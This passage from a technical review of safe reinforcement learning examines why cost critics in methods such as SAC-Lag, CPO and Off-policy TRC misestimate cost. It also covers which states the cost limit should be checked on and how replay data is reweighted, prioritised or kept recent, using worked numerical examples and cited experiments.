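The bias is now −0.125 instead of +0.5. With three equally good actions instead of two, the same calculation gives about 5.16, which is again too high. Clipping lowers the estimate by an amount that has no fixed relation to the error it should cancel. In *Handling Cost and Constraints with Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Markowitz, Silverberg and Collins therefore doubt that any such correction will exactly cancel the upward bias.

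Designers accept slightly low reward estimates because the policy avoids undervalued actions, so these errors spread less. The equivalent precaution for cost would be to train two cost critics and use the *higher* value, which standard SAC-Lag does not do.

### What the error does to the limit

Suppose the policy's true discounted cost is 6, the critic's estimate is 4.2 and the limit is 5. With a step size of 0.01, a multiplier update based on the true cost would change λ by 0.01 × (6 − 5) = 0.01. The update based on the estimate changes it by 0.01 × (4.2 − 5) = −0.008, which reduces the penalty on cost even though the policy is over the limit.

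If the critic's estimate stays 1.8 too low, λ keeps falling until the policy is risky enough for the estimate to reach the limit of 5, at which point the true cost is 6.8. A constant underestimate therefore has the same effect as a higher limit, and training can settle at this higher cost without the error showing in the learner's own records. A constant overestimate of 1.8 would hold the true cost at 3.2, which is safe but gives up reward. In PointGoal1, with the usual limit of 25, a discounted estimate that is 1.0 too low would let the agent spend about 35 steps per episode inside hazards.

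A learner that sets λ from measured episode costs would detect the excess cost, but it could still choose badly between actions if the critic underestimates cost most for the most dangerous ones.

### What researchers have measured

To measure the error, researchers pause training, run the current policy for many episodes and compare the average discounted cost with the critic's estimate. Wu and colleagues did this for SAC-Lag on two tasks, using 100 episodes per comparison. The critic severely underestimated the cost, and the policies exceeded the cost limit. Adding a safety margin to the estimates improved constraint satisfaction, which suggests that the low estimates were at least partly responsible for the violations.

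On the hopper and PointButton2, Wu and colleagues also ran other off-policy methods with 1, 10 and 20 updates per environment step. This extra training on the same data raised the methods' rewards but did not bring their costs under control. That would be expected if the cost error comes from the way the critic learns, and not just from too little training.

Gao and colleagues found underestimation in on-policy learning too. They tested CPO and PID Lagrangian, a method that adjusts λ with a feedback controller. Their reference values were averages over 1,000 episodes, which have about a third of the random error of averages over 100. Both methods' cost estimates were consistently and significantly too low in several environments. Both methods discard their data after each round of updates, so old data in a replay buffer cannot explain the underestimation.

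The minimisation argument does not fit this result perfectly either. CPO's critic estimates the cost of states, without taking an action as input, and the policy learns from sampled actions instead of following the critic's gradient towards lower-cost actions. The policy therefore has less opportunity to exploit errors for particular actions. Part of the gap may come from delay in the critic's learning. A new network's estimates start near zero while true costs are positive, and Gao and colleagues note in an appendix that an initial estimate is likely to be too low in high-cost regions. A critic that lags behind a policy whose cost is rising would also give estimates that are too low. Their measurements do not separate these explanations.

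Gao and colleagues also tried using the higher of two cost critics' estimates, with PID Lagrangian on PointGoal1 and CarGoal1. This reduced the underestimation but did not remove it. They attribute this to the networks changing slowly, which keeps the two critics' errors correlated. If both critics are too low for the same action, taking the higher value helps little.

### How the multiplier changes the sign

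Zhang and colleagues questioned whether cost estimates are always too low. The policy maximises reward minus λ times cost, so it favours low cost estimates more strongly as λ grows. When λ is very large, the policy depends almost entirely on cost, and the minimisation bias has its full effect.

The example with two actions shows how the bias can depend on λ. Suppose again that both actions have a true cost of 5 with errors of plus or minus 1, but that passing on the left earns 1 more reward. The two cost estimates can differ by at most 2. If λ is below 0.5, even that difference, multiplied by λ, is less than the extra reward, so the policy always passes on the left and the estimated cost of its choice averages 5, with no bias. If λ is above 0.5, the policy passes on the right whenever the estimated cost there is lower by 2, and the average falls to 4.5.

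To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained SAC on the speed-limited hopper for 200,000 steps with λ fixed at 0, 0.1, 0.5 or 1. At each setting, they compared estimated with true cost for targets that used the lower, the higher or the average of two cost critics' estimates. The sign of the bias changed with λ. Their plots appear to show overestimation at λ = 0 and underestimation at the other three values. They concluded that no fixed correction suits all of training, because λ changes throughout.

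The minimisation argument explains why underestimation would disappear at λ = 0, but not why the estimates would become too high. One possible reason is that the hopper's reward and cost both increase with speed. A policy that only maximises estimated reward may pick actions whose reward and cost are both overestimated, as if the actions were faster than they are. If so, the result might not hold for navigation, where reward and cost are less closely related. Zhang and colleagues ran this test on only one task.

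The dependence on λ may also make the error grow and shrink during a run. An underestimated cost lowers λ, which weakens the preference for low cost estimates. The underestimate may then shrink until λ rises again. None of these studies tracked λ and the bias together to see if this happens.

### When one critic learns reward and cost together

Some learners subtract a fixed penalty for each violation from the reward and train critics on the result. Markowitz, Silverberg and Collins studied value errors under such "mixed-sign" rewards in the Safety Gym tasks with the most obstacles, comparing the critics' estimates with the discounted returns the agents achieved. SAC and TD3 underestimated the value in every task with the Point and Car robots. With Doggo, a four-legged robot whose actions have 12 dimensions instead of 2, the direction of the error varied.

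This is the reverse of the usual overestimation of reward, and it occurred even though both SAC and TD3 use clipping to keep values from being too high. The effect on behaviour was also the reverse of what the cost-critic studies would suggest, which shows that errors in the values can make an agent too cautious as well as too reckless. Across 24 combinations of robot, obstacles, task and penalty, with five training runs each, SAC and TD3 usually collected reward well only when they nearly ignored the penalty. Otherwise they tended to give cost more weight than the paper's own method did, and earned much less reward.

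Markowitz and colleagues trace the problem to the start of training. Off-policy learners tend to put too much weight on their earliest experience, and an untrained agent can influence some parts of the reward much more easily than others. If it learns early that hitting obstacles is bad but seldom reaches a goal, avoiding obstacles may dominate its later learning.

Two of their experiments help separate the effect of old data from other causes. In the first, they reset the networks to random weights every 200,000 steps but kept the replay buffer, and the critics' errors on transitions outside the buffer fell. Since the old data was still there, part of the error must have come from how the networks had trained on it. In the second, they used a policy update that makes sampled actions more or less likely according to how much better than average they are. SAC and TD3 instead move the policy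 directly towards the action with the highest critic estimate. The new method also learned from a replay buffer, but its value errors were much smaller, even with a single critic. This supports the view that moving the policy towards high estimates causes much of the error. However, the methods also differed in other ways, including how they encouraged exploration, which may account for some of the difference.

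In a further set of tests, the reward and cost critics were separate and the penalty weight λ was learned. SAC, TD3 and the new method all brought the cost to its target, but they differed in reward. SAC was much safer here than SAC-Lag was in Wu and colleagues' tests. The learners updated λ from the cost measured in the most recent round of training, not from the critic, so a biased estimate could not distort λ. SAC and TD3 also had two cost critics, and the cost limit was fairly loose, at half the cost of an agent trained for reward alone. The result does not show which of these differences mattered most.

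Together with the on-policy results of Gao and colleagues, these experiments suggest that old data alone does not explain the errors. Old data probably makes them larger, as Wu and colleagues argue, but the size of that effect is still unknown because none of the four studies varied the age of the data while keeping everything else the same.

### Reward estimates inside the safe region

Liu and colleagues suggested in 2026 that distribution shift may also harm the reward critics of safe learners. If the policy spends most of its training over the cost limit or close to it, the critics are trained mostly on unsafe behaviour. When the policy gets under the limit, they have few examples for estimating the value of careful behaviour. If they underestimate it, the policy may go back over the limit for reward that was also available below it. Changing λ cannot fix this, because the error differs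 above and below the limit.

The explanation is plausible for navigation, where an agent that has just learned to reach goals often drives through hazards on the way. It fits the speed-limited tasks less well. An untrained ant or walker barely moves, so its first data are well within the speed limit. The buffer probably lacks examples of skilled running just below the limit, so a reward critic could misjudge such running even with plenty of safe data.

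Liu and colleagues present the idea as a possible contributing factor. They compare the rewards and costs of trained policies, but do not check the reward critics' estimates against actual returns on either side of the limit. Their method kept costs lower and steadier on most tasks. However, it also directly pushes the policy towards actions with lower estimated cost, which could produce that improvement even if the reward critics were equally accurate everywhere.

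## On which states should the limit be checked?

Even with an error-free cost critic, a learner can break the limit or give up reward unnecessarily if it checks the limit on the wrong states. The limit applies to the expected cost from the start of an episode, but the usual multiplier update averages the critic over states from the replay buffer, which come from every part of an episode. In the SGPC paper, Liu and colleagues define the limit over initial states but write the loss for λ as an average over the buffer.

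### From the start or on average

Take an episode of ten steps with γ at 0.9, in which the agent incurs one unit of cost on the last step and none before it. At the start, that cost is nine steps away, so its discounted value is $0.9^9$, or about 0.39. It rises to 0.9 one step before the cost and 1 at the last state. The average over the ten visited states is

$$\frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=0}^{9}0.9^{k}=\frac{1-0.9^{10}}{10\,(1-0.9)}\approx 0.65 .$$

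With a limit of 0.5, the policy satisfies the constraint, but the average is above the limit. The learner therefore raises λ, and the policy gives up reward to reduce a cost that was already acceptable.

If the cost instead falls on the first step, the value from the start is 1.0, twice the limit. The other nine states have no cost ahead of them, so the average over all ten states is only 0.1, and the learner lowers λ even though the policy is breaking the constraint.

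A unit of cost at step *t* of a *T*-step episode, counting from 0, adds $\gamma^t$ to the value from the start and $(1-\gamma^{t+1})/(T(1-\gamma))$ to the average. For 1,000 steps and γ at 0.99, a cost before about step 240 adds more to the value from the start than to the average, and a later cost adds less.

The example also assumes that all the states come from the current policy, but a replay buffer also contains states from earlier policies. Suppose the true long-run cost is 1 on open floor and 6 near hazards, and the current policy spends 90% of its time on open floor, for an average of 1.5. If earlier policies split their time equally between the two areas, a buffer full of their data gives an average of 3.5. With a limit of 2.5, λ rises even though the current policy's average is below the limit.

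Some algorithms draw both states and actions from the buffer. In Wu and colleagues' algorithm, the estimate used to adjust λ is computed from the stored action, so it describes an agent that repeats one old action and then follows the current policy.

### Converting an episode limit

With γ at 0.99, an episode limit of 25 over 1,000 steps becomes a discounted limit of about 2.5. *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which introduced an off-policy method called CVPO, derives this conversion by assuming that a violation is equally likely at every step. If the episode limit is *L*, each of the *T* steps then has an expected cost of *L*/*T*, and the discounted sum is

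$$d=\frac{L}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}=L\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T}}{T(1-\gamma)} .$$

The conversion can fail badly when cost is uneven. The table shows four policies that each incur exactly 25 units of cost per episode, which is the limit. The values assume a perfect critic that counts no cost after the episode ends.

| When the 25 costly steps occur | Episode total (limit 25) | Value from the start (limit 2.5) | Average over visited states (limit 2.5) |
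|---|---|---|---|
| First 25 steps | 25 | 22.2 | 0.3 |
| Steps 101–125 | 25 | 8.1 | 1.7 |
| Steps 501–525 | 25 | 0.15 | 2.5 |
| Evenly through the episode | 25 | 2.5 | 2.3 |

Costs late in the episode barely affect the value from the start. A robot that avoided hazards for 500 steps and then spent the remaining 500 inside them would have a total cost of 500, twenty times the limit, but its discounted cost from the start would be about 0.65, well under 2.5. Such a policy is unlikely in PointGoal1, where the robot keeps passing hazards on its way to new goals and the cost is probably spread fairly evenly over the episode. The problem would be more serious for a delivery route whose only dangerous junction is near the end.

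The average over visited states follows the episode total more closely, except when the cost comes early. If a policy runs for a long time and its behaviour settles down, the next state has the same distribution as the present one. The average value $\bar Q$ must then equal the average cost per step $\bar c$ plus γ times itself:

$$\bar Q=\bar c+\gamma\bar Q\quad\Rightarrow\quad \bar Q=\frac{\bar c}{1-\gamma}.$$

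At 25 costly steps per 1,000, $\bar c$ is 0.025 and $\bar Q$ is 2.5, which matches the converted limit. Wu and colleagues define their constraint this way, over the states the current policy visits in the long run. Under that definition, averaging over states is correct, and the remaining error comes from using old states and actions instead of current ones.

The right choice of states therefore depends on which limit the designer means. The discounted constraint of a CMDP should be checked at initial states. For a limit on the undiscounted episode total, the quantity reported in benchmarks, it is usually better to average over the states the current policy visits.

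Episodes that end early cause another problem, because the formula needs a fixed *T*. Suppose a walker falls after 200 steps, and 25 of those steps, evenly spread, were over the speed limit. Its episode total is exactly 25, but its discounted cost from the start is about 10.8, more than four times the discounted limit that the formula gives for 1,000 steps. In the notes to the original CVPO code, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, the developers advise keeping episode length fixed for this reason. They changed their test tasks so that episodes end only at the step limit. Zhang and colleagues object that real tasks seldom allow this.

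### A buffer of initial states

Zhang and colleagues keep a second buffer that holds only the first state of each episode. To update λ, the learner samples a batch of these states, uses the current policy to choose an action in each, and compares the critic's average estimate with the limit. In the ten-step example, a perfect critic would give 0.39 for the late cost and 1.0 for the early one, and λ would move in the right direction in both cases.

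The environment chooses where each episode starts, so an initial state stored early in training is as good a sample as a recent one, provided the task stays the same. However, the critic trains on few initial states. With 1,000-step episodes, only one transition in 1,000 begins an episode, so only about one in four batches of 256 from the main buffer contains such a transition. The critic's estimates at initial states therefore depend heavily on values bootstrapped from later states, including any errors in those values.

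Zhang and colleagues tested the initial-state buffer by removing it from their full method on two speed-limited tasks. Without the buffer, the method was too conservative on Walker2d, where its cost stayed far below the limit. On Swimmer, in which a snake-like body moves through fluid, its cost went far over the limit. With the buffer, the method finished with an average cost of 77.9 against a limit of 81.9 on Walker2d, and 24.1 against 24.5 on Swimmer.

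The opposite errors fit the argument that the average can be wrong in either direction. On Walker2d, the buffer average is too high, probably because the body starts at rest and the first state has less cost immediately ahead than a state in full stride. The Swimmer result is harder to explain, but the buffer may still have held many states and actions from earlier, slower policies, which would lower the average.

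The version without the initial-state buffer used stored actions as well as stored states, so the test does not isolate the effect of the choice of states. The base algorithm also differed between the tasks. Walker2d used SAC, and Swimmer used TQC, a relative of SAC that learns a distribution of returns. There is therefore good evidence that the comparison with the limit matters, but weaker evidence about how much of the error comes from using the wrong part of the episode.

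### Recentring the critic on measured cost

Liu and colleagues use recent episodes to shift the critic's estimates. Their method guides the policy towards nearby actions with lower estimated cost when the critic puts it over the limit, so an error in the overall level of the estimates would trigger the guidance at the wrong times. They estimate this error as

$$\hat g_c=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\text{batch},\,a\sim\pi}\big[Q_c(s,a)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{recent episodes}}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}c_t\Big]$$

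and subtract it from the critic's value before comparing that value with the limit. The correction assumes that the critic is wrong by about the same amount everywhere.

The two averages in the formula cover different states and different lengths of remaining episode. Liu and colleagues point this out and describe the term as a practical heuristic, not an unbiased estimate of the critic's error. In the ten-step example, with a perfect critic and the cost on the last step, the batch average is 0.65 and the measured cost is 0.39, so the formula gives an error of 0.26 when the true error is zero. Subtracting 0.26 lowers the estimate at the first state from 0.39 to 0.13.

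When the cost falls on the first step, the formula gives 0.1 − 1.0 = −0.9, and subtracting this value raises every estimate by 0.9. The last nine states have no cost ahead of them, but they then appear well over a limit of 0.5.

The difference can also hide a real error in the critic. If the critic is 0.3 too low everywhere and the cost comes at the end of the episode, the batch average is 0.35, close to the measured 0.39, so the correction raises the estimates by only 0.04. In long episodes with fairly even cost, the two averages should agree much better, and the correction would mostly reflect real critic error.

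Liu and colleagues leave the correction out of the loss they give for λ, so the correction affects only the guidance. They state the limit as 25 and describe no conversion. With γ at 0.99, reaching a discounted cost of 25 takes about 29 consecutive steps inside a hazard, which should be rare in PointGoal1. But in their tests, turning the guidance on reduced the average cost in PointGoal1 from 22.4 to 12.6. Guidance that was almost never active could hardly have done that, which suggests that the code converts the limit somewhere.

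### Measured cost in place of the critic

A learner can avoid both mismatches by using the undiscounted cost of recent training episodes to adjust λ, as OmniSafe does. The benchmark limits this same quantity, and measuring it requires no critic, no conversion and no assumption about when cost occurs. The measurement also remains correct when episodes end early.

Averaging over more episodes gives λ a less noisy signal but an older one. If the cost of single training episodes varies as much as it did in Liu and colleagues' tests of SAC-Lag on PointGoal1, an average over 20 episodes has a standard error of about 5.5. Reducing it to 2.5, a tenth of the limit, takes about 95 episodes, or 95,000 steps. With one update per step, the policy changes 95,000 times while the agent collects those episodes, so the average mixes costs from all those versions of the policy.

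Measured cost also includes the effects of random exploration. Tests often use the action at the centre of the policy's distribution instead of a random sample, and this is the default in FSRL, another open-source library of safe learning algorithms. A robot that enters hazards only because of random steering would then have a lower cost in tests than the cost used to set λ. The gap could be larger if a method explores with a deliberately riskier policy. Li and colleagues keep a separate buffer of recent data, but use it to control how far the agent explores.

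### What the public code compares

Published programs differ in both the cost figure and the form of the limit, sometimes within one library.

| Code | Cost figure that adjusts λ | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| OmniSafe, SAC-Lag and TD3-Lag | Measured cost of recent training episodes | Per episode |
| FSRL, Lagrangian methods | Measured cost of recent training episodes | Per episode |
| FSRL, CVPO | Cost critic, averaged over buffer states | Converted |
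| Wu and colleagues, hazard tasks | Cost critic plus a margin, averaged over stored states and actions | Converted |
| Wu and colleagues, speed tasks | The same | Not converted |

The last two rows come from the code for Wu and colleagues' method, *CAL* (zifanwu, 2024). For the speed tasks, the code compares the configured limit directly with the discounted critic's estimate. This is correct if the limit is already discounted, but about ten times too loose if the limit is an episode total over 1,000 steps. For the hazard tasks, the code also trains the cost critic to bootstrap past the end of each episode, as if the robot carried on. When cost is spread evenly across steps, this removes the small shortfall in the last row of the earlier table, where the average was 2.3 instead of 2.5.

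The constraint in the CVPO paper applies to each state separately, which is stricter than a limit on any average. In the ten-step example with the late cost, each of the last seven states would break a limit of 0.5. But FSRL's version uses a single multiplier for the whole batch, so it enforces the limit only on average over the sampled states.

None of these programs uses a buffer of initial states. OmniSafe and FSRL's Lagrangian methods avoid the question of which states to use.

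These differences can also affect published comparisons. Liu and colleagues took their CVPO baseline from FSRL and their SAC-Lag and TD3-Lag baselines from OmniSafe. If they left the update rules unchanged, CVPO controlled the critic's average over old states, while the other two controlled measured episode cost. Some of any difference in how well the baselines kept to the limit of 25 could then be due to the different quantities they compared with it.

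## Can old data be reweighted or selected to fit the current policy?

A learner can fit old data to its current policy by giving each stored action a weight, or by choosing which transitions to train on. The weights correct for how often the old policies chose each action, but not for how often those policies visited each state. The weights also become too noisy over long episodes. Choosing transitions can let the learner train on more of the rare costly ones, but it can also distort the cost estimates.

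### Weighting a stored action

Suppose a buffer holds 100 visits to a spot just before a hazard. The old policy pushed on in 50 of them, at a long-run cost of 6, and turned away in the other 50, at a cost of 1. The average is 3.5. The current policy pushes on only 20% of the time, so its true average is 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0. *Importance weighting* recovers this figure from the old data by multiplying each record by

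$$\rho=\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\mu(a|s)},$$

where μ is the behaviour policy. The weight is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for pushing on and 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for turning away, and the weighted average is (50 × 0.4 × 6 + 50 × 1.6 × 1)/100 = 2.0. The learner has to know μ(a|s), so it must store the probability of each action along with the transition, which SAC-Lag does not do.

The weighted estimate is right on average, but it is noisier because some records count for more than others. The average squared weight roughly measures how much precision is lost. Here it is 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 1.6² = 1.36, so 100 old records give an estimate about as precise as 100 / 1.36 ≈ 74 new ones would.

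To weight a whole episode, the learner multiplies the ratios of all its actions. If every step has the same mismatch, the average squared weight after *T* steps is $1.36^T$. After 10 steps that is about 22, and 1,000 stored episodes are worth about 46 new ones. After 25 steps it is about 2,200, and they are worth less than one. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Off-Policy TD-Learning via Generalized Bellman Operators* (2021) likewise describes an exponentially large factor in the variance of plain importance sampling.

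SAC-Lag can use old data without reweighting because its targets cover only one step, but an algorithm needs weights when it evaluates a whole policy from old actions or uses several recorded steps in one target.

### Predicting a new policy's cost

Off-policy TRC both reweights and selects old data to fit the current policy. Kim and Oh (2022) built it from their earlier on-policy method, TRC, in *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk*. Like CPO, it estimates a candidate policy's cost before running that policy and allows only small changes to the policy. It limits the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average cost over a given fraction of episodes, those with the highest costs.

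In each round, the agent collects 1,000 new steps with the current policy π. The learner uses only these to measure π's expected discounted cost, $C(\pi)$. It then uses the replay buffer to predict how the cost would change under a candidate policy π′:

$$\hat C(\pi')=C(\pi)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s,a\sim\mu}\!\left[\frac{\pi'(a|s)}{\mu(a|s)}\,A_c(s,a)\right].$$

The *cost advantage* $A_c(s,a)$ is $Q_c(s,a)$ minus its average over π's actions in that state, so it is positive for actions that cost more than that average. Kim and Oh call the whole formula a surrogate because it is used in place of a cost that nobody has measured.

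At the spot before the hazard, π's average cost is 2.0, so pushing on has an advantage of 4 and turning away has an advantage of −1. If the candidate pushes on 30% of the time, the weights are 0.6 and 1.4, and the weighted average is 0.5 × 0.6 × 4 − 0.5 × 1.4 × 1 = 0.5. This is the extra cost of letting the candidate choose once at this spot and then going back to π. Without the weights, the average would be 1.5. If the candidate is the same as π, the weighted average is exactly 0, so the estimate equals the fresh measurement, however old the buffer is.

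CVaR also depends on how much the cost varies between episodes, so the method needs a surrogate for the expected *squared* cost, $S(\pi)$:

$$\hat S(\pi')=S(\pi)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{s,a\sim\mu}\!\left[\frac{\pi'(a|s)}{\mu(a|s)}\,A_s(s,a)\right].$$

Here $A_s$ is the same kind of advantage, but for the squared total cost. The γ² comes from squaring the total. If a step has cost *c* and the discounted cost after it is *C′*, then $(c+\gamma C')^2=c^2+2\gamma cC'+\gamma^2C'^2$. A separate critic learns the squared total cost from targets of this form.

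Kim and Oh then assume that the discounted cost of an episode follows a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution. For the worst fraction *q* of episodes, this gives

$$\text{CVaR}_q(\pi')\approx\hat C(\pi')+\frac{\phi(\Phi^{-1}(q))}{q}\sqrt{\hat S(\pi')-\hat C(\pi')^2}.$$

The symbols φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. The square root is the estimated standard deviation. At *q* = 0.125, the factor multiplying it is about 1.65, so an expected cost of 2.0 and an expected squared cost of 5.0 give a standard deviation of 1 and a CVaR of 3.65. At *q* = 1, the factor is 0, so the CVaR equals the expected cost. The experiments used both values of *q*, with a limit of 0.025/(1 − γ), which is 2.5 when γ is 0.99.

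The Gaussian assumption is a poor fit for hazard tasks. SAC-Lag's test costs on PointGoal1 had a mean of 21.3 and a standard deviation of 24.4, and a Gaussian with those figures would give about 19% of episodes a negative cost. The two surrogates can also be inconsistent. If $\hat C$ is 2.0 and noise pushes $\hat S$ down to 3.9, the estimated variance is $3.9 - 2.0^2 = -0.1$, which has no real square root.

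### A step size that depends on the buffer

The surrogates still average over the states the old policies visited. The resulting error in the expected cost has a bound, which Kim and Oh take from an earlier off-policy method by Meng and colleagues:

$$\big|C(\pi')-\hat C(\pi')\big|\;\le\;\frac{4\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;D(\mu,\pi')\;D(\pi,\pi').$$

Here ε is the largest absolute cost advantage. *D* is the largest difference between two policies' action distributions in any state, on a scale from 0 for identical policies to 1 for policies that never choose the same action. The error is at most a constant times the new policy's distance from the behaviour policy, times its distance from the current policy.

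The two distances are multiplied because the error arises only when both are nonzero. If the new policy acts just like the current one, the average advantage is 0 in every state, so the mix of states in the buffer makes no difference. If the buffer contains the right mix of states, the surrogate is exact even when the new policy acts differently.

The bound is far too loose to use as a safety margin. With γ at 0.99, ε at 1 and both distances at 0.05, it allows an error of 99, while the limit is 2.5. The bound for CVaR has the same product with a larger constant. That constant looks doubtful, because one step of the proof replaces a sum of two standard deviations in a denominator with the CVaR estimate. This step is valid only if the estimate is smaller than the sum, which it often won't be.

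Kim and Oh leave the error term out of the constraint, since it would force very small updates, and limit the distances with a *trust region* instead. They measure distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they separate. Let *K* be the divergence between the buffer's policy and the current one, *x* the divergence between the current policy and the new one, and δ the size of the region. The rule is

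$$x+\sqrt{Kx}\le\delta\quad\Rightarrow\quad x\le\delta+\frac{K}{2}-\sqrt{K\Big(\delta+\frac{K}{4}\Big)}.$$

With entirely fresh data, *K* is 0 and the policy can use the whole budget δ. With δ at 0.01 and *K* at 0.04, the permitted *x* is

$$0.01+0.02-\sqrt{0.04\times0.02}\approx0.0017,$$

or 17% of the budget. The experiments used a stricter δ of 0.001, which would leave only about 2% at the same divergence.

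The policy's actual movement shrinks less than these percentages suggest. For Gaussian policies of equal spread, the KL divergence is half the squared distance between their centres, with distance measured in standard deviations. With δ at 0.01, the centre of the policy can move by 0.14 standard deviations in one update with a fresh buffer, and by 0.06 with the older buffer.

As the policy moves away from the stored data, its updates get smaller, until newer data replace the old. The main experiments used a buffer of 50,000 or 100,000 steps, depending on the task, so the oldest data were about 50 or 100 rounds old. The practical rule uses the average divergence over stored states instead of the maximum, which the bound requires, so a policy can stay inside the region and still change a lot in a few rare states, which may be dangerous.

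### Targets over several recorded steps

The advantages come from critics, which need targets of their own. If a target contains several recorded costs, it needs weights for the old policy's later actions. *Safe and Efficient Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2016) introduced a compromise called Retrace, which caps each importance weight at 1. Off-policy TRC uses this version for cost:

$$\bar V_t=c_t+\gamma V_c(s_{t+1})+\gamma\kappa\,\bar\rho_{t+1}\big(\bar V_{t+1}-V_c(s_{t+1})\big),\qquad \bar\rho=\min\Big(1,\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\mu(a|s)}\Big).$$

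$V_c(s)$ is the critic's cost estimate for state $s$, and κ is a fixed number between 0 and 1 that reduces the influence of later steps. The first two terms form an ordinary one-step target. The last term adds information from later records about the next state.

With κ = 1 and γ = 0.99, suppose the immediate cost is 0, the critic estimates a cost of 2.0 for the next state, and the later records give an estimate of 5.0. If the current policy is half as likely as the old one to take the next recorded action, the target is 1.98 + 0.99 × 0.5 × 3 = 3.465. If it is at least as likely, the weight is capped at 1 and the target is 4.95. If it would never take that action, the later records have no effect and the target is 1.98.

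Because no weight exceeds 1, their product cannot exceed 1 either. *The Reactor* (2017) notes that, with finitely many states and actions, Retrace still converges to the correct Q-function for a fixed policy. The cap does not prevent convergence because each added term is a weighted prediction error, and these terms average 0 once the Q-function is correct, whatever the weights.

However, capped weights can only shrink the product, so later records soon lose their influence when the current policy is less likely to choose the recorded actions. According to *Improving the Efficiency of Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning by Accounting for Past Decisions* (2021), a later action cannot reverse an earlier reduction, so the method may discard useful data too soon and learn more slowly.

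Off-policy TRC also departs from Retrace in a way that could add bias. Retrace estimates the value of a state and action together, so it doesn't need to reweight the first stored action. The critics in off-policy TRC take only the state as input, but the printed formula still doesn't reweight the first action. At the spot before the hazard, the resulting targets would average 3.5, the cost under the old policy's choice, while the current policy's cost is 2.0.

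A follow-up by Kim, Lee and Oh (2023), *Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints*, multiplied uncapped ratios in the critics' targets. They accepted more noise because they thought the bias of one-step targets was more dangerous and could make a policy too risky or too cautious. They also went back to a trust region of fixed size.

### Old data without the corrections

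To test the corrections, Kim and Oh gave buffer data to the original TRC, which treated the data as if the current policy had just produced them. This version had more violations during training than off-policy TRC. A violation is a single step with a cost of at least 0.5, which in the hazard tasks means coming within 0.2 metres of an obstacle. The violation count does not measure how often a policy exceeded its CVaR limit. The paper shows the result only as training curves.

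Kim and Oh credit the surrogates, but the original TRC also lacks the shrinking trust region, and the test does not separate the effects of these two differences. The test supports the view that a method designed for fresh data cannot simply be given old data instead. It provides little evidence about SAC-Lag, whose critics were designed to work without fresh data and whose policy update ignores the stored actions.

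### Keeping the data recent

A learner can reduce the mismatch without weights by ignoring old transitions. Some methods do this only where the mismatch matters most. SafeSAC-H, the algorithm in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints* (2024), updates λ using only recent samples because that update needs states from the current policy. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) uses "past but recent experience" to learn how close each state is to a future cost. Covering enough states with fresh data alone would take many more samples and put the agent in danger more often.

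Gao and colleagues instead limit how far each update can move the policy, so that the unsafe states they keep in memory stay relevant to it.

An age limit also discards rare costly transitions. An agent that spends 25 of every 1,000 steps in hazards leaves about 25,000 costly transitions in a buffer of a million, but only 500 in the latest 20,000 steps. As the agent becomes safer, recent data contain even fewer. *Replay For Safety* (Szlak and Shamir, 2021) cites an earlier experiment in ordinary reinforcement learning, where performance fell when the buffer was either too small or too large. Few controlled tests have studied age limits in safe reinforcement learning.

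### Replaying surprising transitions

*Prioritised experience replay*, which Schaul and colleagues introduced, draws a transition more often when the critic's prediction for it was further from the target. In the standard form, which *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, the probability of drawing transition *i* and the weight that corrects for it are

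$$P_i=\frac{p_i^{\,\omega}}{\sum_k p_k^{\,\omega}},\qquad w_i\propto\Big(\frac{1}{N P_i}\Big)^{\beta}.$$

The priority $p_i$ is the size of the prediction error plus a small constant, and *N* is the number of stored transitions. When ω = 0, every transition is equally likely to be sampled. The exponent β rises to 1 during training, gradually strengthening the correction.

Suppose 2.5% of the transitions in the buffer are costly, and their errors are ten times as large as those of the rest. With ω at 1, a batch of 256 contains about 52 costly transitions, instead of the six expected under uniform sampling. With β at 1, each one counts for a tenth as much as an ordinary transition, so the costly group's total influence and the average update stay the same. The cost signal is steadier, though, because each batch contains more distinct hazards.

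Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, ran one of the few tests of this idea in safe reinforcement learning. They trained a version of SAC-Lag on simulated traffic reconstructed from real recordings. The cost, an estimate of collision risk and harm, was usually close to 0 but occasionally spiked. They based each replay priority on both critics' errors, giving the larger error up to five times as much weight as the smaller one.

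They then measured the risk to other road users in 75 unfamiliar scenarios. The cost included the risk to everyone on the road for one set of agents, and only the risk to the agent's own car for the other.

| Risk included in the cost | Cost limit | Risk to others, prioritised replay | Risk to others, uniform replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.6 | 0.071 | 0.165 |
| Everyone | 0.75 | 0.088 | 0.139 |
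| Everyone | 1.0 | 0.099 | 0.134 |
| Own car only | 0.6 | 0.099 | 0.154 |
| Own car only | 0.75 | 0.157 | 0.128 |
| Own car only | 1.0 | 0.119 | 0.176 |

Prioritised replay gave the lower risk in five of the six comparisons, though most of the standard deviations were almost as large as the averages. In the training results for a limit of 1.0, uniform replay did not bring the cost under the limit. Prioritised replay also failed when Li and Okhrin removed the network's memory of earlier time steps, but it came closer. The test does not show whether the cost errors alone would have been enough to set the priorities, or whether the cost critic became less biased.

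### Keeping rare failures in a separate buffer

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) train a critic to predict whether a simulated four-legged robot will fall within a set number of steps. They store safe and unsafe transitions separately and draw 80% of every critic batch from the unsafe buffer. The robot falls less often as it improves, so a single buffer would fill with safe walking and the critic might forget earlier falls. PPO trains the policy on fresh data. The main ablation varies how far ahead the critic predicts but keeps the 80% share fixed, so the effect of the sampling is unknown.

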